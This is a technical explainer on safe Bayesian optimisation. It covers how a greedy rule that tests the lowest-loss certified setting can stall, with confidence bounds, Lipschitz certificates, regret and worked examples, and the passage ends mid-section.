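# Greedy sampling inside a known safe region, and how it gets stuck in safe optimisation

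## Optimising a system when its safe limits are unknown

Safe optimisation is the search for the best setting of a system by experiment, where no experiment may do harm. The system may be a robot, a medical device or an industrial plant, and a setting is anything the operator can choose, such as the gains of a controller or the current through an electrode. Nobody knows beforehand exactly which settings are harmful, so the experiments must locate the safe limits while staying within them.

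The simplest way to run such a search is greedy. It always tests the setting with the lowest loss, the quantity to be minimised, among those already shown to be safe. *Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a heuristic that performs decently but may get stuck in a local minimum, because it does nothing to ensure that the search reveals more about the limits. Assessing this criticism requires a way to certify that a setting is safe before anyone tests it, and a fair standard for how well a safe search could have done.

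### The problem

Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015), in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, tuned the two gains of a small commercial drone's position controller, one multiplying the drone's position error and the other its velocity. In each test the drone had to move one metre, and the loss over five seconds of flight increased with control effort and with squared errors in position, speed and tilt. They had no model of the manufacturer's on-board software, so they could learn the loss for a pair of gains only by flying the drone with them. They started from gains that kept the drone stable but performed poorly, and searched a grid of 10,000 pairs, some of which were certain to crash the drone.

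An ordinary optimiser is dangerous here. Bayesian optimisation, a standard family of methods for expensive experiments, fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to choose an informative next test, often far from anything tried before. Berkenkamp and colleagues note that a standard version would have started with the pair of gains the model was least certain about, and that pair makes this drone unstable. Their search, which tested only gains it could show to be safe, made 30 flights without an unsafe test and found gains that gave a fast, smooth response.

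Controller tuning is the best-documented application. Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning*, reviewed 110 papers that tuned real hardware by Bayesian optimisation, with and without safety constraints. In medicine, *Failure modes and mitigations for Bayesian optimization of neuromodulation parameters* warns that slightly too much current in the wrong part of the brain is enough to start a seizure, and that sensitivity differs between patients, so a single set of fixed limits is inadequate.

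Write x for a setting, D for the set of all settings on offer and f(x) for the loss. The task is then:

minimise f(x) over D, while q(x₁) ≥ 0, q(x₂) ≥ 0, … for every setting tested.

The function q is the safety constraint, and a setting x is safe when q(x) is at least zero. For a robot near an obstacle, q could be the smallest distance to the obstacle along the trajectory. For the drone, q was the margin by which the flight beat a minimum standard of performance. The reasoning was that an unstable drone scores far worse than a stable one if the flight lasts long enough. In both cases the operator does not know q, and each test returns only a noisy reading, y = q(x) + noise.

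The problem is difficult because every test must be safe, so a single unsafe test counts as a failure. *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2019) points out that some earlier methods for handling unknown constraints required only the final answer to be safe and allowed unsafe tests along the way. Because the readings are noisy, the best available guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the entire run contains no unsafe test, where δ is a small number chosen by the operator.

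Even that promise needs two assumptions. The first is a seed, which is one or a few settings that the operator knows to be safe before the search starts. Without a seed, the first test might be unsafe. The second is that q is somewhat smooth. If q could jump arbitrarily between neighbouring settings, a good reading at one would give no information about the next, and the operator could only find out whether a setting is safe by testing it, which the rule forbids.

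Seeds are often easy to find in robotics, where a simulator or an engineer's experience can supply a setting that works, if poorly. The seed must exceed the safety threshold by some margin. Berkenkamp and colleagues could not set their threshold equal to the initial controller's performance, because no neighbouring controller would then have qualified as safe and the search could not have moved beyond the seed. *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026) still assumes a non-empty set of safe settings at the start. *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2026) notes that a poorly defined seed, combined with cautious exploration, can confine the search to the region around it.

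### Bounds on an unknown constraint

Most work in the field expresses smoothness numerically with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a best guess for q at every setting and an uncertainty about that guess. Its main component is a kernel k(x, x′), which specifies how similar the values of q at two settings should be. This similarity usually decreases as the settings get further apart.

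Suppose the operator has tested n settings and collected the readings in a list y. Let k(x) be the list of kernel values between x and each tested setting, K the table of kernel values among the tested settings themselves, σ² the variance of the noise and I the identity matrix. With a prior guess of zero everywhere, the posterior mean, that is, the best guess after seeing the data, is

μ(x) = k(x)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ y.

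In words, it is a weighted sum of the readings, in which readings from similar settings generally count for more. The posterior variance is

s²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ k(x),

which is the uncertainty before any test, minus whatever the tests have removed. The readings y do not appear in this second formula. With the kernel fixed, how much a test reduces the uncertainty depends on where it is made and on the noise, and its outcome plays no part.

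From these come the confidence bounds, a lower and an upper one:

l(x) = μ(x) − β·s(x) and u(x) = μ(x) + β·s(x).

The factor β sets the width of the bounds. A larger β makes the bounds more reliable and the search more cautious. In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) require that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true function lie between the bounds at all settings and all times simultaneously. An ordinary error bar that is right, say, 95% of the time at any single setting is not enough, because the search checks thousands of settings after every test and wrongly certifying just one as safe can cause damage. Theory supplies values of β that meet the requirement, but most experimenters pick a number themselves (2 on the drone), and the formal guarantee then no longer holds.

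To illustrate the bounds, suppose the kernel has k(x, x) = 1, the noise variance is 0.01, β = 2, and a single test has returned a reading of 2.

| Kernel value between x and the tested setting | Mean μ | Uncertainty s | Lower bound l | Upper bound u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the tested setting itself) | 1.98 | 0.10 | 1.78 | 2.18 |
| 0.9 | 1.78 | 0.44 | 0.89 | 2.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.87 | −0.74 | 2.73 |
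| 0 (unrelated) | 0 | 1 | −2 | 2 |

Nobody has tested the close neighbour in the second row, but its lower bound is positive, so the operator may try it next. The setting in the third row is still off limits, even though its best guess is almost 1.

### The pessimistic and the optimistic set

The bounds on q define two sets of settings. The pessimistic set contains every x with l(x) ≥ 0, where q is high enough even if it is as low as the data allow. Only these settings may be tested. The optimistic set contains every x with u(x) ≥ 0, where q could still be high enough. As long as the bounds hold, every setting in the pessimistic set is safe and every setting outside the optimistic set is unsafe. Settings in the optimistic set but not the pessimistic one could be either.

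Each test tightens the bounds, so the pessimistic set tends to grow and the optimistic set to shrink. To prevent the pessimistic set from ever shrinking or the optimistic set from ever growing, Prajapat and colleagues keep the highest lower bound and the lowest upper bound found so far in the run, so a setting stays certified once it has been certified.

The second route to a certificate uses a Lipschitz constant L, a bound on how fast q can change per unit of distance. If d(x, x′) is the distance between two settings, then q(x′) cannot be lower than q(x) − L·d(x, x′), and q(x) in turn is no lower than l(x). So a test at x certifies every x′ with

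l(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ 0.

Each tested setting is surrounded by a ball of certified settings with radius l(x)/L. If the lower bound l(x) is 0.6 and q changes by at most L = 2 per unit of distance, the radius is 0.3. Near the edge of safety, where l(x) is close to zero, the ball shrinks to almost nothing and progress slows. Prajapat and colleagues prove that adding these balls can only enlarge the pessimistic set, because a setting is at distance zero from itself and so everything certified by the bounds alone stays in. They also prove that, with the correct L, this adds no unsafe settings.

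The optimistic set also has a Lipschitz version, which is stricter than requiring u(x) ≥ 0. Turchetta and colleagues add x′ to the set if some x in the current safe set satisfies u(x) − L·d(x, x′) − ε ≥ 0, where ε is the accuracy to which the search tries to learn q. They then repeat the step from the newly added settings until no more qualify. An unexplored setting far away can have a large upper bound simply because there are no data near it. This version excludes such a setting if no chain of safe tests could reach it even if q were as high as its upper bounds allow.

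Researchers disagree about how much to rely on L. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) argues that engineers can often derive it from physics or from a detailed simulation. If they can also bound the noise, they don't need a statistical model for safety. When no reading errs by more than E, a reading y at x guarantees that q(x′) is at least y − E − L·d(x, x′). But Berkenkamp and colleagues treated L as another number to tune and dropped it on the drone, and Turchetta and colleagues left it out of their experiments because it is hard to estimate for an unknown function. Underestimating L is worse than overestimating it, because it can certify unsafe settings rather than just waste tests.

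### How far a safe search can get

Certification feeds on itself, since each newly certified setting can be tested and may certify others. Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, used this to define the most that any safe search could achieve. Suppose the search knew q to within ε everywhere in a set S. It could then extend S to

R_ε(S) = S together with every x′ for which some x in S has q(x) − ε − L·d(x, x′) ≥ 0.

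The reachable safe set is the set we get by applying this step to the seed, then to each successive result, until it adds nothing new.

In an invented example, six settings lie in a row, one unit apart. The seed is setting 0 and L is 1.

| Setting | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint q | 1.5 | 2.3 | 1.9 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| Loss f | 10 | 8 | 7 | 5 | 4 | 1 |

All six settings are safe. With ε = 0.2, the seed has a margin of 1.5 − 0.2 = 1.3, enough to certify its neighbour at distance 1. Setting 1 has a margin of 2.1, enough to certify settings 2 and 3. Setting 3 has a margin of only 0.9, which is less than the distance to setting 4, and no other certified setting is close enough to certify setting 4 either. The reachable safe set is therefore {0, 1, 2, 3}. If the operator learns q more precisely and lowers ε to 0.05, setting 3's margin rises to 1.05, enough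 to certify setting 4. Setting 5, the best of all, cannot be certified even with perfect knowledge of q at the other five, because setting 4 is too close to the limit.

The fair benchmark is therefore the lowest loss in the reachable safe set, here a loss of 5 at the coarser tolerance, not the global minimum of 1. A search that tested setting 5 would have avoided harm only by luck, because the data it could safely collect would look the same if that setting were harmful. A method willing to take that chance would sometimes cause harm. In the experiments of Sui and colleagues, an optimiser with no safety rule did better than the benchmark by testing unsafe settings. Good regions completely cut off from the seed are an extreme case of the problem with setting 5.

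The benchmark depends on the assumption that the searcher knows only L about the shape of q. A Gaussian process model involves more assumptions, and its lower bound can certify a setting that no Lipschitz ball covers. Sui and colleagues allow this in a variant of their method, but their theoretical limit on the number of tests then grows with the number of all settings in D instead of the number of reachable ones.

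The definition hardly changes when there are several constraints, such as a minimum distance from a wall and a maximum motor temperature. In *Bayesian optimization with safety constraints*, Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2021) admit a new setting only when it has a certificate for every constraint, though the certificates may come from different tested settings.

### What the search is trying to minimise

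Papers in this field differ on whether the searcher knows the loss, which matters for any sampling rule. Prajapat and colleagues assume a known loss, such as a robot's distance from its goal. The searcher can then compute the best setting in the pessimistic set without experiments, and tests serve only to learn q. For the drone, both the loss and the constraint were unknown. The search then also needs confidence bounds on f, and a test may be worth running to learn about either function.

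The drone experiment and the original formulation by Sui and colleagues used the same measurement for loss and safety, so a setting counted as unsafe when its performance was too poor. The best setting then also has the largest safety margin. Berkenkamp and colleagues separated the two in work first circulated in 2016, because low loss and safety often conflict in practice. For example, a robot's shortest path may pass close to an obstacle. The lowest loss is then right at the safety limit, where settings are hardest to certify as safe.

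Regret measures how far a search falls short of the benchmark f*, the lowest loss in the reachable safe set. The simple regret is f(x̂) − f*, where x̂ is the setting the search finally recommends. The cumulative regret is the sum of f(x) − f* over all tests. In the six-setting example with ε = 0.2, a search that tests settings 0, 1, 2 and 3 in turn and recommends setting 3 has a simple regret of zero and a cumulative regret of 5 + 3 + 2 + 0 = 10. If the system then remains at setting 3, the cumulative regret stays at 10 and the average regret per test falls towards zero. Prajapat and colleagues aim for this kind of decline in average regret.

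An engineer tuning a drone in a laboratory will mostly care about simple regret, because a poor test flight matters little if the drone doesn't crash. Sui and colleagues give a guarantee of this kind, showing that after a bounded number of tests, the recommended setting is, with high probability, within ε of the benchmark. Cumulative regret matters more to a patient with a stimulator, who experiences every setting tested. Tests made only to enlarge the safe region don't increase simple regret if the total number of tests is large enough, but they add to cumulative regret when their loss is high.

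## The greedy rule and why it is widely used

A greedy search needs a seed and confidence bounds on q. It then repeats four steps:

1. Compute the pessimistic set from the current bounds.
2. Find the setting in that set with the lowest loss.
3. Test this setting and record q, along with the loss if that is also unknown.
4. Update the model with the new readings and go back to step 1.

In the earlier example of six settings in a row, L = 1 and a test leaves the lower bound at the tested setting 0.2 below the true q. The pessimistic set starts with only setting 0, so the greedy rule tests it first, and its lower bound of 1.3 certifies setting 1. Setting 1 has a loss of 8, compared with 10 for setting 0, so the rule tests it next. Its lower bound of 2.1 certifies settings 2 and 3. The rule skips setting 2 and tests setting 3, whose loss of 5 is the benchmark at this tolerance. The search took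 three tests and had a cumulative regret of 5 + 3 + 0 = 8, compared with 10 for the search that visited the settings in order.

The loop has no built-in stopping condition, so the operator has to end it, for instance when the budget runs out or the rule keeps choosing the same setting.

### Versions of the rule

Step 2 depends on what the searcher knows about the loss. If the loss is known, the rule minimises f(x) over the pessimistic set. Prajapat and colleagues describe this form of the rule and warn about it. A greedy robot with a known goal would go to the certified position closest to that goal and keep choosing that position until the pessimistic set changed.

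If the loss is unknown, the searcher fits a second Gaussian process to the loss readings, with mean μ_f(x) and uncertainty s_f(x). The crudest option is to test the certified setting with the lowest mean. This ignores s_f(x), which may be large at the other settings, so the search can settle on the first decent setting it finds.

A more adventurous option is to minimise the lowest plausible loss,

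μ_f(x) − β·s_f(x), over all x in the pessimistic set.

Sui and colleagues call this rule SAFE-UCB. It is the counterpart of GP-UCB, a standard method of Bayesian optimisation that applies the same formula to every setting in D. UCB stands for "upper confidence bound", because GP-UCB maximises a reward; for a loss, the matching bound is the lower one. GP-UCB's average regret per test provably falls towards zero, but it can test harmful settings. Sui and colleagues introduced SAFE-UCB as a heuristic to compare with their own method, SafeOpt, which also tests settings to enlarge the safe region. Their convergence proof covers only SafeOpt.

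Expected improvement, another common choice, measures how much a test should lower the best loss found so far, f_best, when a worse result counts as zero:

EI(x) = (f_best − μ_f(x))·Φ(z) + s_f(x)·φ(z), with z = (f_best − μ_f(x)) / s_f(x).

Here Φ and φ are the cumulative distribution function and density of the standard normal distribution. The safe version maximises EI(x) over the pessimistic set, which excludes settings that haven't been certified safe. Earlier methods for unknown constraints, such as the 2014 constrained expected improvement listed in *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2018), often instead combine a score for the loss with the probability that a setting is safe.

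The versions can disagree about the same data. In this invented case, f_best is 5 and β is 2:

| Certified setting | Mean loss | Uncertainty | Lowest plausible loss | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.9 | 0.05 | 4.8 | 0.10 |
| B | 5.1 | 0.5 | 4.1 | 0.15 |
| C | 6.0 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 0.08 |

The posterior mean is highest at A, which offers a small and nearly certain gain. SAFE-UCB picks C, which is probably worse than the best setting so far but is the most uncertain. Expected improvement picks B.

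All of these rules maximise an acquisition function over the safe set, a template given in *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Bottero, Luis and colleagues, 2024). An acquisition function is the score a Bayesian optimiser uses to rank possible tests. Any score designed for ordinary optimisation can be used in this template.

### Reasons to choose it

Every greedy test is useful in itself because it tries a setting that the operator might want to keep. A patient with a stimulator, for example, spends the trial on settings that look good. If the loss is known, the search can also stop at any time and leave the system at the best setting certified so far. A test made only to enlarge the safe region is useful only if the enlargement leads to a better setting.

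The rule also avoids a large computation. SafeOpt must find the expanders, which are the certified settings whose tests could show that further settings are safe. It checks for each certified x whether some uncertified x′ satisfies u(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ 0. With half of a 50 × 50 grid certified, that means about 1.6 million pairs, which is manageable, but a grid with 50 values for each of six parameters has more than 15 billion settings. Fiedler and colleagues put the practical limit for methods of this kind at about three parameters. Versions that don't use L must add a hypothetical reading at each candidate and recompute the lower bounds elsewhere.

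A greedy rule does not need a set of expanders, exact or approximate. Even methods that explore use shortcuts to find this set. For example, *Safe Bayesian Optimization for Complex Control Systems via Additive Gaussian Processes* (2024) replaces the exact expanders with certified settings whose lower bound is within a small tolerance of the safety limit.

Existing optimisation software can run the greedy rule with one added constraint, which keeps each test inside the safe set. Fiedler and colleagues point out that a test's safety depends on whether it lies in a valid safe set, not on how the optimiser chose it. Their greedy method, LoS-GP-UCB, uses SAFE-UCB's formula but certifies settings only by Lipschitz balls. The program searches each ball separately, following the gradient from several starting points, and these searches can run in parallel. Fiedler and colleagues implemented the method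 in BoTorch, a standard library for Bayesian optimisation. The operator can tune β without risking an unsafe test, because β plays no part in certification in this method.

The greedy rule also suits short trials. Tests on physical systems are expensive, so Fiedler and colleagues limited their main simulated runs to 20 tests. An early test at the edge of the safe region may help only after several more tests, and a short run may end before then.

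Fiedler and colleagues tested LoS-GP-UCB in simulations on 100 one-dimensional functions, with 1,000 runs on each. It did only slightly worse than a version with expanders and the same safety rule, and better than a SafeOpt variant with rigorous, and therefore wider, confidence bounds. They suspect that their choice of β = 2 helped by making the search moderately aggressive.

The set-up also favoured a greedy rule, because one function served as both performance and safety measure, and each seed came from the same safe interval as the global optimum. The tests with two, six and ten parameters compared LoS-GP-UCB only with random search, so they don't measure what it loses by ignoring expanders.

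### People search in a similar way

*Better safe than sorry* (Schulz, Huys and colleagues, 2016) studied how people handle the same problem. In the first experiment, 61 participants played blocks of up to ten trials. On each trial they chose one of 21 inputs to an unknown function and collected the output as their score. An output below a visible threshold ended the block, and on average half of the inputs were unsafe.

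The researchers then used a regression to see which inputs people preferred. Going by its coefficients, being in the certified set multiplied the odds of an input being chosen by about 4.8, and being a possible best input multiplied them by a further 5.6. Being an expander multiplied them by only about 1.1, which was not statistically significant. In the decision tree that best fitted the choices, people followed the greedy loop by first judging whether an input was safe and then looking for the best one among the safe inputs.

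The second experiment, with 62 participants, used a grid of 21 × 21 inputs. In the blocks with a threshold, people stayed close to the starting point and again showed no tendency to expand the safe set. This time the best-fitting tree used only an input's probability of being safe. People still showed a weak preference for inputs that might be the best, so the harder task made them more cautious than greedy.

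Schulz and colleagues conclude that a safe-optimisation model describes people well, but people neglected expanders, so the greedy rule matches their behaviour more closely than SafeOpt does. They suggest that the short task or risk aversion could explain this neglect. The payment scheme is consistent with these explanations, since participants earned a bonus on their total score and an unsafe choice ended the block early. The experiments don't show what people would do with a hundred trials and a reward only for the final answer.

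### Passive expansion

A greedy search often makes progress even though nothing in step 2 favours a larger safe set. Any test narrows the bounds nearby, so a test chosen for its low loss may also enlarge the pessimistic set. This passive expansion isn't certain, because a reading of q that is lower than expected also lowers the best guess for q nearby, which can cancel the gain from narrower bounds.

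The greedy rule works best when the loss falls towards the boundary of the certified region. The certified setting with the lowest loss then lies on the boundary, where a test is most likely to certify new settings. Once the region has grown, the lowest loss lies on the new boundary, and the process repeats. For example, when a robot heads for a goal outside its certified region, the certified point closest to the goal always lies on the boundary, so the robot advances until an obstacle gets in the way.

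A setting on the boundary of the certified region is not necessarily close to being unsafe. In the six-setting example, setting 1 was on the boundary when the rule tested it but had the highest q, so one test certified two more settings. Repeated tests of the same setting can also expand the region. If the rule stays at setting 3 long enough to reach the finer tolerance of 0.05, it certifies setting 4 and moves there next because the loss is lower.

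Rules that reward uncertainty about the loss get some extra passive expansion, because settings on the boundary tend to be far from the data and so their plausible losses reach lower, as with setting C in the table. This lasts only while the best setting could still be on the boundary. Bottero and colleagues illustrate this with max-value entropy search, an acquisition function that gives higher scores to tests likely to reveal more about the best achievable value. In their example, the score was at first highest on the boundary. After several tests there, the model gave a good loss near the boundary very little probability, and the score there vanished. The search would then stay in the interior for many tests, although further tests on the boundary could still have enlarged the safe set.

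For SAFE-UCB we can work out roughly when this happens. Suppose the search has measured the best certified setting accurately and found a loss of f_min. SAFE-UCB will test a boundary setting x only if μ_f(x) − β·s_f(x) is at most about f_min, which means

β·s_f(x) ≥ μ_f(x) − f_min.

If the boundary setting looks worse by 3 and β is 2, the greedy rule stops testing it once s_f(x) drops below 1.5. This condition includes neither the uncertainty about q nor the tolerance ε to which the operator wanted to learn q.

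### Optimism about the loss is not optimism about the constraint

SAFE-UCB appears to explore because it favours unfamiliar settings whose loss could plausibly be low. This is enough in ordinary optimisation. If a setting could be the best, its lowest plausible loss stays low until GP-UCB tests it, so GP-UCB doesn't overlook any promising setting forever.

This argument fails when the rule is confined to the pessimistic set. A setting outside the set may have a very low plausible loss, but SAFE-UCB never compares it with the others. It also does not use the upper bound on q, which shows where further settings might prove safe. The rule is therefore optimistic about f and pessimistic about q, and except in special cases such as some linear problems, it can miss the best reachable setting however long it runs.

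Bottero and colleagues give an example with separate functions for performance and safety. The best reachable setting lay beyond the right edge of the initial safe region, but performance at that edge was poor. Max-value entropy search, confined to the safe set, concentrated on the left edge, where the best setting within the current region probably was. Its samples gave a good deal of information about the loss there, but did not expand the region far enough to the right to find the better setting.

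The search therefore needs to explore the constraint separately. *Adaptive and Safe Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions via One-Dimensional Subspaces* (2019) notes that restricting tests to the estimated safe set makes exploration harder, because the search must learn about both the loss and the constraint. *Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (2020) presents SGP-UCB, an algorithm that tests randomly chosen settings from the seed until the safe set has grown sufficiently, then chooses tests using an optimistic rule for the loss.

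## How the greedy rule gets stuck: a worked example

A greedy search can get stuck even with only one parameter, exact readings and an operator who knows the loss everywhere. An example like this also shows what the operator must give up to free the search, which can be more than the operator gains.

### The stalling condition

Let x be the setting with the lowest loss in the pessimistic set. The greedy rule can make no further progress when two things are true:

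- the search already knows q(x) accurately, and
- q(x) − L·d(x, x′) is negative for every setting x′ outside the pessimistic set.

Testing x again then returns a value that is already known. This certifies nothing new, so the pessimistic set does not change and x still has the lowest loss in it. The rule therefore picks x again.

If all certificates come from Lipschitz balls, the second condition follows from the first. Any setting close enough to x joined the pessimistic set when the search measured q(x), so any setting still outside the set is too far from x for that measurement to certify it. With exact readings, a known loss and a finite grid, every greedy run therefore ends in this state. The run has stalled only if a better setting could still be shown to be safe. Otherwise, it has found the best reachable setting and is finished.

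The reachable safe set grows if any setting in it can certify a new one as safe, but the greedy rule tests only the setting with the lowest loss. The rule therefore stalls when every setting that could expand the set has a higher loss than x.

### Two valleys and a ridge

In this invented example, the settings run from 0 to 10 and the seed is 2. The constraint q equals 1 everywhere, so every setting is safe, but the operator doesn't know this and can rely only on L = 1. The operator knows the loss, which is the smaller of (x − 2)² and (x − 8)² − 1. It has one valley at 2, where the loss is 0, and a slightly deeper one at 8, where the loss is −1. A ridge between them peaks at about 8.5 near setting 4.9.

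The search tests 2 and measures q(2) = 1. This certifies every setting within a distance of 1 from 2 as safe, so the pessimistic set is the interval from 1 to 3. The lowest loss in that interval is 0, at 2, so the rule tests 2 again. This adds no information, so the rule keeps testing 2 forever, even though 8 has a lower loss and can be reached through a chain of safe tests.

To get there, the search has to test the certified setting nearest to 8 each time, whatever its loss:

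| Setting tested | Loss | Total loss so far | Certified interval afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 to 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 5 | 1 to 5 |
| 5 | 8 | 13 | 1 to 6 |
| 6 | 3 | 16 | 1 to 7 |
| 7 | 0 | 16 | 1 to 8 |
| 8 | −1 | 15 | 1 to 9 |

No safe search can do this in fewer steps, since each test extends the interval by at most 1. Stopping halfway is the worst option. An operator who returns to the greedy rule after testing 5 has incurred a total loss of 13, and the rule immediately selects 2 again because the best new setting, 6, has a loss of 3.

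The outcome depends on the seed. From a seed at 5, the first test certifies 4 to 6, where the lowest loss is 3, at 6. The greedy rule moves to 6, then to 7 and then to 8, without any deliberate exploration. From a seed at 4, it moves to 3, then to 2, and stays there. The greedy rule stalls from seeds below 4.875, which make up almost half of the possible seeds.

The stall also depends on how far one certificate reaches. If q(2) were 6 instead of 1, the first test would certify everything up to 8, and the rule would jump over the ridge on its next test. The same would happen if the operator could justify L = 1/6. Since q never changes in this example, L = 1 is a valid but very conservative bound, which is part of the reason for the stall.

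### When escaping is worth the cost

Suppose that every test counts, as for a patient who experiences each setting. All the counts here leave out the first test at 2, which every strategy shares. Staying at 2 costs nothing per test. The walk to 8 costs 16 over five tests and then gains 1 with every test at 8, so after n tests its total loss is

16 − (n − 5) = 21 − n.

The walk beats staying at 2 only if the run exceeds 21 tests.

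A more thorough operator might first certify the whole range from 0 to 10. This takes eight tests, at 1 and at each whole number from 3 to 9. Their losses also add up to 16, because the extra tests at 1, 8 and 9 have losses of 1, −1 and 0. Each later test lowers the total by 1, so the total after n tests is 16 − (n − 8) = 24 − n, and full exploration comes out ahead after 24 tests.

| Tests after the first | Total loss, staying at 2 | Total loss, walking to 8 | Total loss, certifying everything first |
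|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 11 | 14 |
| 21 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 24 | 0 | −3 | 0 |
| 100 | 0 | −79 | −76 |

The greedy rule can therefore be the right choice for a short run. Here, 20 tests are too few for either kind of exploration to make up for its extra loss. In general, if an escape takes k tests with a total extra loss of C and leads to a setting that is better by g per test, it makes up for that loss after k + C/g tests, so a smaller improvement takes longer. If the valley at 8 were better than the one at 2 by only 0.1, the walk would need 192 tests to make up for its loss.

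If only the final setting matters, however, as with simple regret, exploration is worthwhile for any budget of at least five tests. The walk certifies 8 after five tests, and the operator can then recommend it on the basis of the known loss. If an engineer tunes a controller for an hour and then runs it for years, n should include those years too.

The operator cannot work out the break-even point beforehand, because it depends on q. Suppose q stayed at 1 only up to setting 4, then fell steadily to 0 at 5. The first three tests of the walk would go as in the table, with the same losses, but the reading of 0 at 5 would certify no further settings. The operator would have lost 13 and would have to go back to setting 2. Stenger and colleagues count this trade-off between expanding the safe set and finding the best setting within it as part of the main challenge of safe Bayesian optimisation.

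### What noise changes

When readings are noisy, repeating a test helps, at least at first. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, β is 2 and the operator averages the readings at each setting separately. After m readings at 2, the lower bound on q(2) is on average 1 − 2 × 0.5/√m. That is 0.5 after four readings and 0.9 after 100, so the right-hand edge of the pessimistic set moves from 2.5 to 2.9. The set would have to extend beyond 7 to include a setting with a lower loss than at 2, but as long as the bounds hold, its edge can never pass 3. The greedy rule therefore still stalls, though more slowly than it would without noise.

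A Gaussian process shares information between settings, so a reading at 2 can also raise the lower bound further away. But this effect fades too. Write s²(x) for the current variance of q at x and σ² for the variance of the noise. A new reading at x can remove at most a fraction

s²(x) / (s²(x) + σ²)

of the variance at any other setting. After 100 readings at x, the fraction is about 1%. The same quantity limits how far the reading can move the best guess elsewhere, so a search that keeps returning to a well-measured setting learns less and less about all the others.

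Noise also increases the number of tests and the total loss needed to escape, because each certificate covers a shorter distance and needs several readings. With four readings per setting and a typical lower bound of 0.5, the walk advances in steps of 0.5. It takes 44 tests to certify 8, at a total loss of 122, and recovers that loss after 166 tests instead of 21. This strengthens the case for the greedy rule in short runs on noisy systems.

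### What an unknown loss changes

If the loss is also unknown, a greedy search can fail in a second way, unrelated to safety. In *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025) studied bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average rewards. Their greedy learner fits a model to the results so far and picks the option the model ranks highest. It can get stuck on a decoy, their term for a wrong model that ranks a suboptimal option highest but predicts that option's average reward correctly. Testing the option repeatedly only confirms the prediction. They prove that if a decoy exists and the learner starts with one noisy sample of each option, it has a positive, though possibly very small, probability of choosing the decoy's top-ranked option for ever. When no decoy exists, the greedy learner's average regret falls towards zero.

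In our example, the role of a decoy is played by a second constraint function that equals 1 up to setting 2 and then falls at a rate of 1, so that everything beyond 3 is unsafe. This function respects L = 1 and gives the same reading at 2 as the true constraint. If it were the true constraint, staying at 2 would be the best decision. Repeated tests at 2 cannot distinguish the two functions, so the trap here does not depend on an unlucky sample.

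The usual fix in ordinary bandit problems is to add a bonus for uncertainty, and SAFE-UCB applies this bonus to the loss. When the loss is known, the bonus is zero everywhere, so SAFE-UCB is identical to the plain greedy rule and also gets stuck at 2.

When the loss is unknown, the bonus sends some tests to the edge of the pessimistic set. With exact readings, a test at 3 certifies every setting up to 4 as safe. Whether the search continues depends on the model's uncertainty about the loss. Suppose the model predicts that each new setting has the same loss as the last one tested. The bonus must then be at least 1 for the rule to test 4, at least 4 for it to test 5 and at least 8 for it to test 6. With β = 2, testing 6 requires an uncertainty of at least 4 about the loss one unit away from the data. With less uncertainty, the search would climb part of the ridge and return to 2.

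With noisy readings the bonus achieves even less. SAFE-UCB stops testing x once β·s(x) falls below the gap to the lowest loss found, which is (x − 2)² on this side of the ridge. If the loss and the constraint have the same kernel and the same noise, then their uncertainties are equal too. The search therefore learns q(x) only to within about (x − 2)², its lower bound there is about 1 − (x − 2)², and tests at x certify settings up to roughly

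x + 1 − (x − 2)².

This is largest at x = 2.5, where it equals 3.25. The bonus has extended the safe region from 3 to about 3.25, but the search needs to get beyond 7. A larger β doesn't help, because it brings the rule back to x for more tests but also widens the bounds on q by the same factor.

Sui and colleagues observed this kind of failure when they ran SAFE-UCB for 100 tests on random functions over a 50 × 50 grid. In some cases it got stuck because it did not expand from boundary settings that performed poorly and were only slightly above the safety threshold. One function determines both performance and safety in their set-up, so these settings have both low performance and a small safety margin. By the same rough calculation as before, the rule stops testing x when its uncertainty falls below q_max − q(x), where q_max is the largest margin found so far. This leaves a lower bound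 of about 2q(x) − q_max, so a boundary setting with less than half of the best margin certifies nothing through its own tests, however long the run.

A simulation in *Near-Optimal Multi-Agent Learning for Safe Coverage Control* (Prajapat, Turchetta and colleagues, 2022) more clearly separates exploring the objective from exploring the constraint. Three drones had to position themselves to cover as many gorilla nests as possible in a sanctuary where bad weather made some areas unsafe. They did not know the density of the nests or the extent of the bad weather. One algorithm, MaCOpt, deliberately measures the density where it is most uncertain. On a day when the whole area was safe, it achieved up to 25% more coverage than a simpler optimistic rule, which got stuck. But when the researchers confined MaCOpt to the pessimistic set and let it measure the constraint only in passing, exploring the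 density was no longer enough, and MaCOpt got stuck too. Averaged over 50 instances of each environment, it quickly converged to much lower coverage than two methods that actively explored the constraint.

Some methods therefore reward expansion separately. For example, *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) gives its uncertainty bonus one weight for exploration and another for expansion.

### Why this is not an ordinary local minimum

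Researchers in this field, including Prajapat and colleagues in their work on non-linear systems, often say that the greedy rule gets stuck in a local minimum or local optimum. The term is accurate for our example, because 2 is a local minimum of the loss over the whole range. But it suggests the familiar failure of gradient methods, which has a different cause and solution.

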